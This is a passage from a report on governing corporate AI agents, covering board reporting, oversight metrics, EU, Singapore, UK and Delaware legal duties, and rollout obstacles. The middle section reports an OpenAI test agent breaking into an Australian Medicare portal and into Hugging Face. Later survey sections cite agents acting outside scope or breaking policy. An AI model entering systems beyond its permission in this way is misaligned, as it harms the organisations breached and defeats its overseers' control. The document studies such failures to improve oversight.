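Even well-informed directors depend on the information that reaches them. Suppose a timber supplier changes its invoicing software and resends 12 old invoices under new numbers. The agent pays all 12 a second time, at $3,000 each. No rule stops the payments, because the supplier is known, the account number hasn't changed and the amounts are small. A few weeks later, the supplier's bookkeeper notices one of the extra payments and calls.

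| Where the news is | What the reader sees | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Control plane's log | 12 payments with their order and invoice numbers, each marked "allowed" | Nothing, but no entry is marked as wrong |
| Error list for the head of accounts payable | "Duplicate, $3,000, recovered" | The cause, and the other 11 payments |
| Chief financial officer's dashboard | 40 errors in 22,000 payments, 99.8% correct | The kinds of error, and about 80 errors that nobody found |
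| Board paper | "Payments agent: within tolerance", in green | The numbers, and any hint that they are incomplete |

The firm is short $33,000 even though nobody in this chain lied. The worst step is the dashboard, which counts every payment without a known error as correct. Reporting "40 errors found, about 120 estimated" would take up little more space and would put the agent over its budget.

The 11 missing payments were overlooked one step earlier. When a clerk records an error, the firm should have the clerk note its cause and search for similar errors. Here, searching the log for second payments against the same order would have found the rest in a few minutes.

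Telukunta and colleagues recommend another of Beer's devices, an alert that goes straight to the responsible executive so that managers in between can't soften it. This suits sudden, serious events, such as an agent that reaches its daily cap or keeps paying after a stop order. It would not have caught the timber invoices, because $3,000 is too small to trigger an alert. If the firm set the threshold low enough to include them, the chief financial officer would get dozens of alerts a week and soon stop reading them.

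### A one-page report

For routine updates, the board needs a page of figures that are hard to misread. This example covers an imaginary quarter of 65 working days.

| Measure | This quarter | How it can mislead, or how staff can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Registry coverage | 300 of an estimated 500 agents (60%) | The estimate leaves out agents that no scan can reach. A narrower definition of "agent" raises the figure overnight. |
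| Agents without a confirmed owner | 18 | Someone can assign all 18 to one manager who has never heard of them. |
| Escalation rate, payments agent | 8%, down from 10% | It falls when the agent improves and also when somebody loosens a rule. |
| Planted faults caught | 39 of 65 (60%, plausibly 48% to 71%) | Easy faults raise the score, and so does a hint to the clerks. |
| Wrong payments sent, by random sample | 6 of 1,000 (plausibly 0.3% to 1.3%) | A sample this size will miss a rare disaster. Checkers who rely on the agent's own notes will find too little. |
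| Time to stop, last drill | 14 minutes | Staff who know the date of the drill are faster. Some firms may time only the button. |
| Bank payments missing from the log | 3 | Zero may mean that nobody compared the two, or compared only one account. |
| Longest time from discovery to senior management | 6 days | Staff can delay the start of the clock by calling an incident a "query". |

Most of these figures are hard to interpret alone. A lower escalation rate is good if the sampled error rate holds steady, but bad if the error rate rises. The 14 minutes it takes to stop the agent are easier to judge as a sum of money. At about two payments a minute, the agent would send 29 more payments in that time, worth roughly $44,000.

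Someone who doesn't run the agents, such as an internal auditor, should produce the page. It should list every change to a definition or rule since the last report, because changing one is the simplest way to improve a figure without improving anything else. I would be wary of adding the count of blocked actions, which vendors' dashboards tend to display, because a high count could mean either that the control plane is effective or that an agent is behaving badly.

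 A single overall score is tempting as well. Telukunta and colleagues offer one for boards, which gives 60% of the weight to a company's weakest area and 40% to the average of all four areas:

score = 0.6 × lowest + 0.4 × average

Most of the 35 deployments the researchers rated scored 0.25 in three areas and 0 in the fourth, the monitoring of interactions. The average across the four areas is about 0.19, but the overall score is only 0.075, because the scoring method stops a strong area from hiding an absent one. However, the researchers chose the weights themselves, and a board that sees only the overall score still has to ask which area is missing.

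### How news of the Medicare breach travelled

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the public learned of it in late September. The agent was an internal model in testing, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so it differs from an ordinary company agent. The case is unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them for most of these dates. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian and others, adds the contacts of 15 and 22 September.

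| Australian date | Who learned or did what |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent, which is researching medical spending, gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check |
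| 14 September | The agency's head of cybersecurity gives other technology executives a first warning |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
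| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

The announcement came 97 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the incident, at least 29 more before OpenAI told anyone in Australia, and the last 14 inside the Australian government. The longest delay was therefore in detection, which no reporting line can shorten. OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed old test runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

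Kwon said the next delay was because OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts first, but the first notice was still inaccurate. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI later said publicly that the model had retrieved some. Kwon told the hearing that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", and Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that OpenAI has promised immediate notice and regular updates. For the payments firm, that would mean a fixed deadline from discovery, a first message that separates what staff know from what they suspect, and a correction to every recipient if the facts change.

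The email also went to the wrong inbox, one that staff checked once a day. They treated the message like any other tip and tested the claim before passing it on. That is reasonable for an anonymous report, but less so when the sender is the company whose agent broke in. A call to a named security officer could have saved several days. Any firm whose agents deal with outside organisations needs such contacts before it has an incident.

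Thresholds can also delay disclosure. OpenAI didn't tell another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, about the agents' activity there until 24 September, because it judged that the activity fell below its threshold for disclosure. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI hasn't explained what its thresholds are.

When the news did reach senior leaders, they had to speak about evidence they couldn't check. Albanese said the agent had written data to a government database, while OpenAI said it had written files. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, suggested the files may have been chart images, which the portal creates whenever someone requests a chart. Neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's activity logs, so outsiders can't determine what it wrote.

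The largest gap in the public record is when OpenAI's executives and board learned of the breach and who decided to wait. Sam Altman, the chief executive, met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, in September before the announcement, and Marles said that Altman didn't mention the breach. *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Albanese later raised it with Altman directly. If Altman knew about the breach when he met Marles, OpenAI needs a stricter rule about when executives must disclose, but if his staff hadn't told him, it needs a faster way for its security team to reach him.

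## Legal duties and personal accountability

When an AI agent causes harm, any legal responsibility falls on a company or a person, because the agent cannot pay damages, lose its job or appear before a parliamentary inquiry. Much AI law concerns the companies that build models, but companies that only use agents have different duties, some of which are much older than AI.

### Air Canada's chatbot

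In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket at full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page with the correct policy, which didn't allow refunds after travel. When the airline refused to pay, Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

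In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and found that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

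The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot in this case only gave information. But a company that lets an agent act has chosen the agent's tools and permissions, so it has an even weaker case for treating the agent as a separate party. If the payments agent sends money meant for a supplier to a fraudster, the company will usually still owe the supplier.

The software's maker may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward as a collective action. Neither ruling released the employers from their own duties or found that Workday had discriminated.

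### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop an AI system and supply it or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, who use one in their work. A firm that buys its agent is a deployer, while one that builds an agent for itself can be both.

Most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, or because its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of these uses. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents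 count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

Paying suppliers is not one of those uses, so the payments agent is probably not high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants for the same firm probably is, and having a person approve each ranking would not change that. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and that the guidelines assess a group of connected agents as a whole.

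General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Suppose the firm buys an office assistant and the personnel department starts using it to rank job applicants. Under the draft guidelines, the assistant may already be high-risk if its maker advertised it for every kind of office work, even if the small print excluded hiring. But if the maker clearly and consistently excluded hiring, the firm has changed the system's purpose and may take on the provider's much heavier duties. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They still give the firm good reason to record each agent's purpose and to notice when staff use it for something else.

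### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 concerns the design of a high-risk system. The provider must supply it in a form that people can oversee. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists five things an overseer must be able to do:

| The overseer must be able to | For an agent that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and spot anomalies | The recruiter knows that it handles career breaks badly, and notices if rejections double |
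| Stay aware of automation bias | The recruiter knows that people tend to follow a ranking |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows what a score of 70 means |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The recruiter can interview someone the agent ranked last |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | The recruiter can stop the ranking without losing applications |

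These abilities have to suit the risk and the system's autonomy, so the Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. It sets a minimum number of reviewers only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 26 concerns the company that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to:

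- follow the provider's instructions
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk, and tell the provider and the authorities
- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first
- keep the logs they control for at least six months
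- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them

The two articles depend on each other. A provider's well-built override function doesn't help if the employer assigns oversight to a trainee who isn't allowed to use it, and even an experienced recruiter can't interpret a score that the provider never explained.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division of labour. The Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but much of the bias comes from working conditions that the deployer controls, such as long queues and tight deadlines. Awareness is also hard to enforce. A provider could add a warning to the screen and claim to have complied, although experiments have found that instructions alone don't prevent the bias.

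Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and distinct roles for everyone involved, while an agent's behaviour changes with its tools and tasks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) goes further and concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If that is right, some companies will have to narrow what their agents do, because better documentation would not make those agents lawful.

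### When the EU rules apply

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed them. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The firm therefore has about a year to prepare its recruiting agent. Under the draft guidelines, the Act generally covers older systems only once their design changes significantly. It would be risky for a company to rely on this if its supplier replaces the agent's model twice a year.

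Every deployer, including the payments firm if it operates in the EU, must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that national authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, though enforcement in practice depends on each country setting up its authority. Laws on contracts, discrimination and personal data also apply in the meantime.

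### Singapore's framework for agents

The most specific official guidance comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It issued a framework for agents in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary, so a company breaks no law by ignoring it, but a court or customer might still ask why the company disregarded well-known official advice.

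IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Boards, executives and department heads set the goals, decide which uses and data are permitted, and establish how staff escalate problems. Product teams build and test the agents, security teams set the minimum protections, and users report faults. Contracts with outside suppliers should specify who is responsible for security, performance and data. If a contract leaves gaps, the company should reconsider whether the risk is acceptable.

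IMDA's advice on oversight is much more concrete than Article 14. A person should approve high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its job. IMDA also recommends checking whether approvers are paying attention by tracking how often they reject or change actions, how quickly they respond, and whether their decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. If no approver can be reached, the system should refuse the action.

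The firm can follow IMDA's framework and still let 900 of its 1,000 daily payments through without a clerk's approval, provided it can explain its choice of threshold. IMDA lists payments among its examples of irreversible actions, which, taken literally, would require a clerk to review all 1,000. But it also acknowledges that continuous oversight becomes impractical at scale, and describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. The advice to keep approval requests short, without long logs, also needs some care, since the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment caught more unsafe requests with a full log than with a brief prompt.

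IMDA added case studies from companies that use agents. Dayos, an automation company, scored its IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them:

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Act without an engineer, with a sample audited every two weeks |
| 30% | Correcting links between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
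| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

This is a sensible way to sort requests, and the last row matters because it keeps some work away from the agent altogether. The account reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licences but no error rates, so it shows that a company can organise oversight this way, but not how well the oversight works.

### Senior managers in British finance

A failure of oversight costs most companies money, but in British financial services a named executive can also lose money or their career. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains that the Senior Managers Regime assigns responsibility for regulated activities to named people, who must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. The regime would typically cover a bank's payments to its customers, but it does not cover a manufacturer's payments for timber.

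The regime doesn't make a manager liable for every error in her area. It has never required senior managers to perform every activity personally, according to *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* by Finn, Stringer and Nakvi. They are judged on whether they organised and supervised the work properly. An older technology case illustrates the standard. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 after the bank moved to a new computer system in 2018 and many customers lost access to their accounts. He had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready, although the supplier had given assurances. An executive who relies on a vendor's statement that its agent is safe could face the same criticism.

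The meaning of "reasonable steps" is less clear for an agent. In July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published the Mills Review of AI in retail finance, which found the regime robust. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that no respondent wanted to change the basic model of accountability. But the review's finding covered AI in the "Operator, Collaborator and Consultant" modes, the three in which people are most involved. The payments agent works in the other two, since a clerk approves 80 payments a day and at best observes the rest. The review called for the FCA to clarify how the rules apply to that kind of autonomy, and for firms to show results through continuous monitoring instead of a single check before launch.

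In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee quoted the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals are "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI, according to Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026). The committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what level of assurance it expects from senior managers. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), but the lawyer David Rundle complained that they did little to clarify its expectations, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

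Six days after that article, on 24 November, the FCA set out its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) summarises it as a reminder that legal obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed. A company offering such an agent must work out which of its activities need the regulator's authorisation. An agent that didn't need it at launch may need it later, for example if the company adds a single tool that can move a customer's money.

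### Directors and officers in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty of oversight that applies in every industry. The duty began with *Caremark* (1996), a lawsuit over a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after illegal payments to doctors. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reasonable system for bringing important information to them. Under later rulings, directors can be liable if they make no effort to set up such a system, or if they have one and consciously ignore it.

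This claim is hard to win because shareholders have to show bad faith, so a board that tried and did badly is usually safe. But the claim can succeed at an early stage if the board had no system at all for monitoring a central risk. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a case against the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell to proceed, after contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received warnings about food safety, but the board had no regular process for hearing about it.

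*McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty to officers, the executives who run the company. Shareholders accused the former head of personnel of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must also gather information and report red flags, usually within their own area of responsibility. It ruled only on whether such a claim could exist and did not find him liable.

For the payments firm, this means the chief financial officer can't treat oversight of the agent as the board's problem. If her staff tell her that the agent keeps paying companies under sanctions and she deliberately does nothing, she may be personally liable. Delaware's courts distinguish between ignoring illegal conduct and accepting a business risk that turns out badly. In 2009, they rejected a claim against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages. A board that knowingly tolerates $1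 million a year in payment errors such as duplicate invoices has probably made a business decision, even if a poor one.

### When the blame falls on the reviewer

These rules all try to place responsibility on people with authority, but in practice blame often falls on people with less authority. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how a person with little control over an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failure. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, this person protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame.

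In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking away from the road, so she was partly at fault. But Uber had given her dull monitoring work that people do badly, and had removed the protection that would have mattered when her attention lapsed.

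A clerk could end up in the same position. Suppose she approves an $8,000 payment to a fraudster, and the log records her name and the time. The log may not show that the screen left out a recent change of account number, or that this was the 70th payment she had approved that day. The firm could dismiss her without changing the screen or the queue of payments.

A well-written law makes it harder for employers to shift blame onto reviewers. Article 26 requires competence, training, authority and support, so an employer that blames an overloaded reviewer may be admitting its own breach. The British regime and the *McDonald's* ruling also push responsibility up to people who can change budgets and staffing. A firm can apply the same idea by asking whether the reviewer had the information, the time and the freedom to refuse. If any of these was missing, most of the responsibility belongs to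 whoever designed the job.

That reply has a limit, because executives can become crumple zones too. A senior manager may answer for an agent whose model she can't inspect and whose supplier changes it without asking her. Wang warns of providers having authority without bearing the consequences, whereas this manager bears the consequences with little authority. Unlike the clerk, though, she can refuse to use the product.

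### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies therefore give false reassurance and let agencies adopt faulty or controversial software on the grounds that a person has the last word. On this view, a weak reviewer can be worse than none, because nobody would have approved the system without one.

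Whether this is true of a company's agent depends on how much of the safety case rests on the reviewer. The payments firm can check by assuming that its clerks catch nothing. The rules would still block 2 of the 10 wrong payments a day. At $1,500 each, the other 8 would cost about $3 million a year, three times what the board accepts, but the firm would survive, and the daily cap would still limit the loss in a disaster. Clerks who catch 60% of the errors in their queue would reduce the annual loss to about $2.1 million. Human review is worth paying for here, but it doesn't bring the agent within the board's limit, so the firm needs better rules or a more limited agent. Green's case is stronger for an agent that rejects job applicants unfairly, because a recruiter who corrects some of the rejections can make the process look fair while most of the harm continues.

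Green would still allow people to oversee algorithms, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The public would then be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead. The public has no vote on a private firm's software, but the firm's board, internal auditors and, in some countries, workers' representatives can do part of this review.

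For the payments agent, the proof could be a trial in which the clerks review old invoices with known errors, using the real screen and a queue of normal length. The board should decide beforehand which result would stop the launch. Because clerks check more carefully when they expect errors, the firm has to repeat the test without warning after launch. This requirement is much better than asking only whether a person is involved, because a firm can fail it.

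### The evidence file

No single law requires the payments firm to collect all the evidence from such a trial and the other controls. But if a regulator, court or large supplier asks how the firm controls its agent, staff will need documents that predate the incident. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* identifies two common gaps. Companies have opinions about whether a system is high-risk but no approved written decision, and they offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people as the provider's most basic task, and this inventory is just as useful to a deployer.

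| Document | What the payments firm should be able to show | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A dated, approved note on why paying suppliers is not a high-risk use, and which changes would reopen the question | "It only pays invoices" |
| Inventory | Every action the agent can take, the data and systems it reaches, its helpers, and who could suffer from an error | The vendor's product diagram |
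| People | The owner, deputy and reviewers, with their training, workload and power to refuse or stop | An organisational chart |
| Limits | The board's decision on the $2 million daily cap and tolerable errors, with its reasons | A general policy on responsible AI |
| Tests of the limits | Forbidden payments that the control plane refused, and log entries matched with bank statements | The vendor's assurance |
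| Tests of the reviewers | Planted errors caught and missed, before launch and since | A log of approvals |
| Payment records | For each payment, the request, the rule, the decision, what the reviewer saw, and the bank's reply | "Payment sent, 10:42" |
| Stop drills | The date, the minutes taken and anything that kept running | A stop button in a menu |
| Incidents | Who knew what and when, whom the firm told, and what it changed | A list of closed tickets |
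| Supplier contract | Who must report faults and model changes, and who keeps which logs | Marketing material |
| Senior management | The reports that executives and directors received, and what they decided | A green status light |

Companies can easily overlook the need to record what the reviewer saw. A log normally stores the decision but not the screen, and software updates may change the screen within weeks. Without a copy of the screen, nobody can tell later whether the reviewer was careless or had no chance to spot the error.

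The EU requires logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months, which is too short for an agent that handles payments. A supplier may dispute a payment a year later, and a lawsuit can take longer. The firm should keep the agent's records for as long as it keeps the payment records, subject to the rules on personal data. It should also review its file on the agent whenever the model, tools or permissions change.

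The file can also hurt the firm. If quarterly samples show twice the tolerable number of errors and the minutes record no response, a shareholder's lawyer has evidence that the board knew. Not measuring errors is a poor way to avoid this risk, though some managers will think it safer. Under *Caremark*, having no system for learning about a serious risk is itself a ground for liability, and the errors remain uncorrected. It is safer to record a decision next to each bad result. That decision can be to accept the loss for another quarter, as long as the record explains why.

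An internal auditor can test the file in an afternoon by picking a random payment from last March and asking for every record that explains it, from the board's limit to the bank's reply. If staff need a week to assemble these records, or have to ask the vendor for them, the auditor has found a gap in the file before anyone outside the firm has.

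## Introducing the controls in a large firm

The payments agent now has an owner, limits, reviewers and a way to stop it, but most of the invented firm's estimated 500 agents have none of these. Many are already in use, so the firm has to add controls without halting the business.

### How far large firms have got

In Futurum's 2026 survey of 820 decision-makers, 62.9% of organisations were at least piloting agents, but only 6.3% governed them by exception. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) of 204 American leaders at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 53% were deploying agents.

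Small changes in wording can change such figures a lot. Futurum Group's *Can Enterprise AI Agents Deliver Value Without Breaking Governance and Trust?* gives 72% instead of 62.9% for the same survey. It describes the 72% once as "piloting or deploying" agents and once as "researching, piloting, or deploying" them, which would include companies that have only researched agents. A language model wrote that page and no editor reviewed it, so the lower figure is safer.

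In June, IBM (2026) published a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, run with Oxford Economics. Two thirds said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, and 77% said adoption was outpacing their ability to govern it. Only 11% felt completely ready for the number of agents they expected within a year. Their organisations averaged 54 agent incidents in the past year, and about nine of those took more than four hours to contain.

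IBM defined an incident as anything unintended or harmful that a person had to correct. By that definition, the payments agent alone could produce 2,500 incidents a year. The executives probably reported only the events that reached them, so the figure of 54 is a better measure of what companies notice than of how often agents fail.

### Surveys of agents that misbehaved

In September, Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, released a Harris Poll survey of 685 chief information officers (CIOs) in eight countries. According to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026), 53% of the British CIOs had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries. Only 49% of the British CIOs could produce an audit trail of an agent's actions, and 68% said it would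 take more than a day to detect a malicious agent.

The British sample was probably small, since IT Brief UK reports that Dataiku's previous survey included 75 British CIOs out of 600. If this one also had 75, the margin of error on 53% is about 11 percentage points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 points. The gap doesn't show that British companies control their agents worse, because their CIOs may notice or admit more. In IBM's *AI Investment in UKI is set to surge 67% by 2028* (2026), technology chiefs in Britain and Ireland gave answers close to the global ones. For example, 83% said that adoption was outpacing governance, compared with 77% worldwide.

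Other surveys produced much higher figures. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA, and *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026) covers figures from ServiceNow. Economist Enterprise (2026) surveyed more than 800 people in business, with support from the data security company Rubrik.

| Reported by | What respondents had experienced | Share |
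|---|---|---|
| The News International, eight countries | An agent broke company policy and affected the business or customers | 31% |
| The News International, UK only | The same | 53% |
| Mascellino | An agent acted outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Kelly, UK only | An "agentic security incident" | 88% |
| Economist Enterprise | A disruptive incident related to agents | 98% |

The surveys give figures as different as 31% and 98% for what sounds like the same thing. Most of the companies behind them sell a remedy, and a broad definition of "incident" makes the remedy look more urgent. The surveys are decent evidence that managers are worried and that many have seen something go wrong. But respondents can report only what they detected, so a company that starts monitoring its agents may report more incidents than one that doesn't.

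The surveys' weakest evidence is on whether controls work. IBM found that companies with controls built into their systems ran 16 times as many agents as those that relied on manual governance, and had 25% fewer incidents. If both figures compare the same groups, the companies with built-in controls had about 95% fewer incidents per agent. That difference is too large to credit to the controls alone. Richer, better-run companies may be more likely both to build controls and to give their agents safer work, or the two groups may count incidents differently. The full study, IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader’s mandate* (2026), describes its findings as associations that do not prove cause.

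### What gets in the way

According to BCG, a large company may run dozens of business platforms, each with several agents and its own way of limiting them. The payments firm might have to set its rule requiring human approval above $10,000 in its finance system, again for a purchasing agent on Amazon's cloud, and again for an assistant in its office software. If the board lowers the limit to $5,000, somebody has to change all three and may miss one. OutSystems, which sells tools for managing agents, surveyed nearly 1,900 IT leaders for *Agentic AI Goes Mainstream in the Enterprise*. It found that 38% of organisations mixed agents they had built with ones they had bought. Only 12% had a central platform to manage them.

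Older systems often can't limit an agent to specific actions. Suppose a finance system from 2004 has a single accounts payable role, which can both pay invoices and edit suppliers' bank details. An agent that only needs to pay invoices would also be able to change bank details. The firm can put a small program in front of the system that holds the login and passes on only payments. But it then has to write and maintain such a program for every old system, and make sure the agent has no other way in. Where an agent only needs to read data, a nightly copy is cheaper and safer, if the work can be done with day-old data.

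Unclear ownership of decisions is harder to fix with software. When KPMG asked leaders who is accountable for business decisions involving AI, 34% said a named senior executive, 32% the chief executive or executive committee, 14% a business unit leader and 10% a central committee. In another survey, of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million, 37% said AI had caused confusion about who owns a decision (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). That survey covered chatbots and older kinds of automation as well as agents.

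IBM Institute for Business Value proposes dividing the work among five groups. In the payments firm, it could look like this:

| Group | What it would do for the payments agent |
|---|---|
| Platform team | Run the control plane, the logs and the agent's identity |
| Risk and compliance | Set the $10,000 threshold within the board's limits |
| Architecture | Make sure no system accepts a payment that bypassed the check |
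| Accounts payable | Answer for errors and handle unusual invoices |
| Incident response | Keep the instructions for stopping and recovery, and run drills |

Dividing the work among five groups matches each job to people who can do it. But each group may assume that another has dealt with a problem, so a single executive must be able to settle disputes between them.

The supply of competent reviewers also limits how many agents can work with approval gates. In KPMG's survey, 43% of leaders named human oversight skills, such as judging when to escalate, among the biggest challenges in deploying agents. Only access to good data ranked higher. The payments agent needs two reviewers for 80 payments a day. If 20 more agents produced similar queues, the firm would need 40 more reviewers, and a clerk who knows invoices can't review contracts or job applications.

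Staff also bypass approval when it takes too long. More than two thirds of the technology chiefs in IBM's study said business units bypass IT to adopt AI. Pogorelec quotes a manager at a Canadian healthcare company who uploads company information to an AI app despite knowing the risk, and who says that "blocking access doesn't work." In the same survey, 87% of respondents wanted faster authorisation, and 91% of those also wanted more effective control. If approving a harmless agent takes six weeks, staff will deploy many agents without approval, and the firm will find them only by searching for shadow AI.

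Controls can also wear out the people who have to use them. KPMG's leaders put the share of employees who resist agents at 20%, up from 5% a quarter earlier. The share who blamed resistance on extra work or complexity rose from 28% to 51%. Adding ten fields to every approval form will increase that resistance.

The last obstacle is dependence on one vendor. In another Harris Poll survey for Dataiku, reported by CIO Dive, nearly three in four of 600 CIOs regretted a major AI vendor or platform decision from the previous 18 months. IBM found that 88% of organisations were moving or planning to move work to another cloud provider, but only 25% of that work was easy to move. Dataiku and IBM both gain from customers who want to switch, but the difficulty is real. Before signing a contract for a control plane, the payments firm should export a set of permission rules and a month of logs, and check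 that its auditors can read them without the vendor's software.

### Whether one control plane should sit above every platform

BCG argues for a single control plane above all platforms, because managing each platform separately duplicates work and hides costs. Teams could still build agents with whatever tools they liked, but the control plane would provide common identities, one registry and rules that block forbidden actions as they happen. A security officer could then see every agent in one place, and a policy change would need one decision instead of one for each platform.

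Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), which assessed 23 products from public documents, warns that showing agents on one screen does not prove that they follow one set of rules or that the rules are enforced. It distinguishes a product's reach, meaning the agents it can list, from its authority, meaning the actions it can prevent. When Microsoft put Agent 365 on general sale in May, for example, the preview that connected it to Amazon's and Google's clouds could discover and list agents there but could not yet start, stop or delete them.

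The payments firm should therefore report three numbers instead of one. Its console might list 300 agents but be able to stop 180 of them and block individual actions by only 60. A board that hears "300 agents under management" will assume the firm can block individual actions by all 300.

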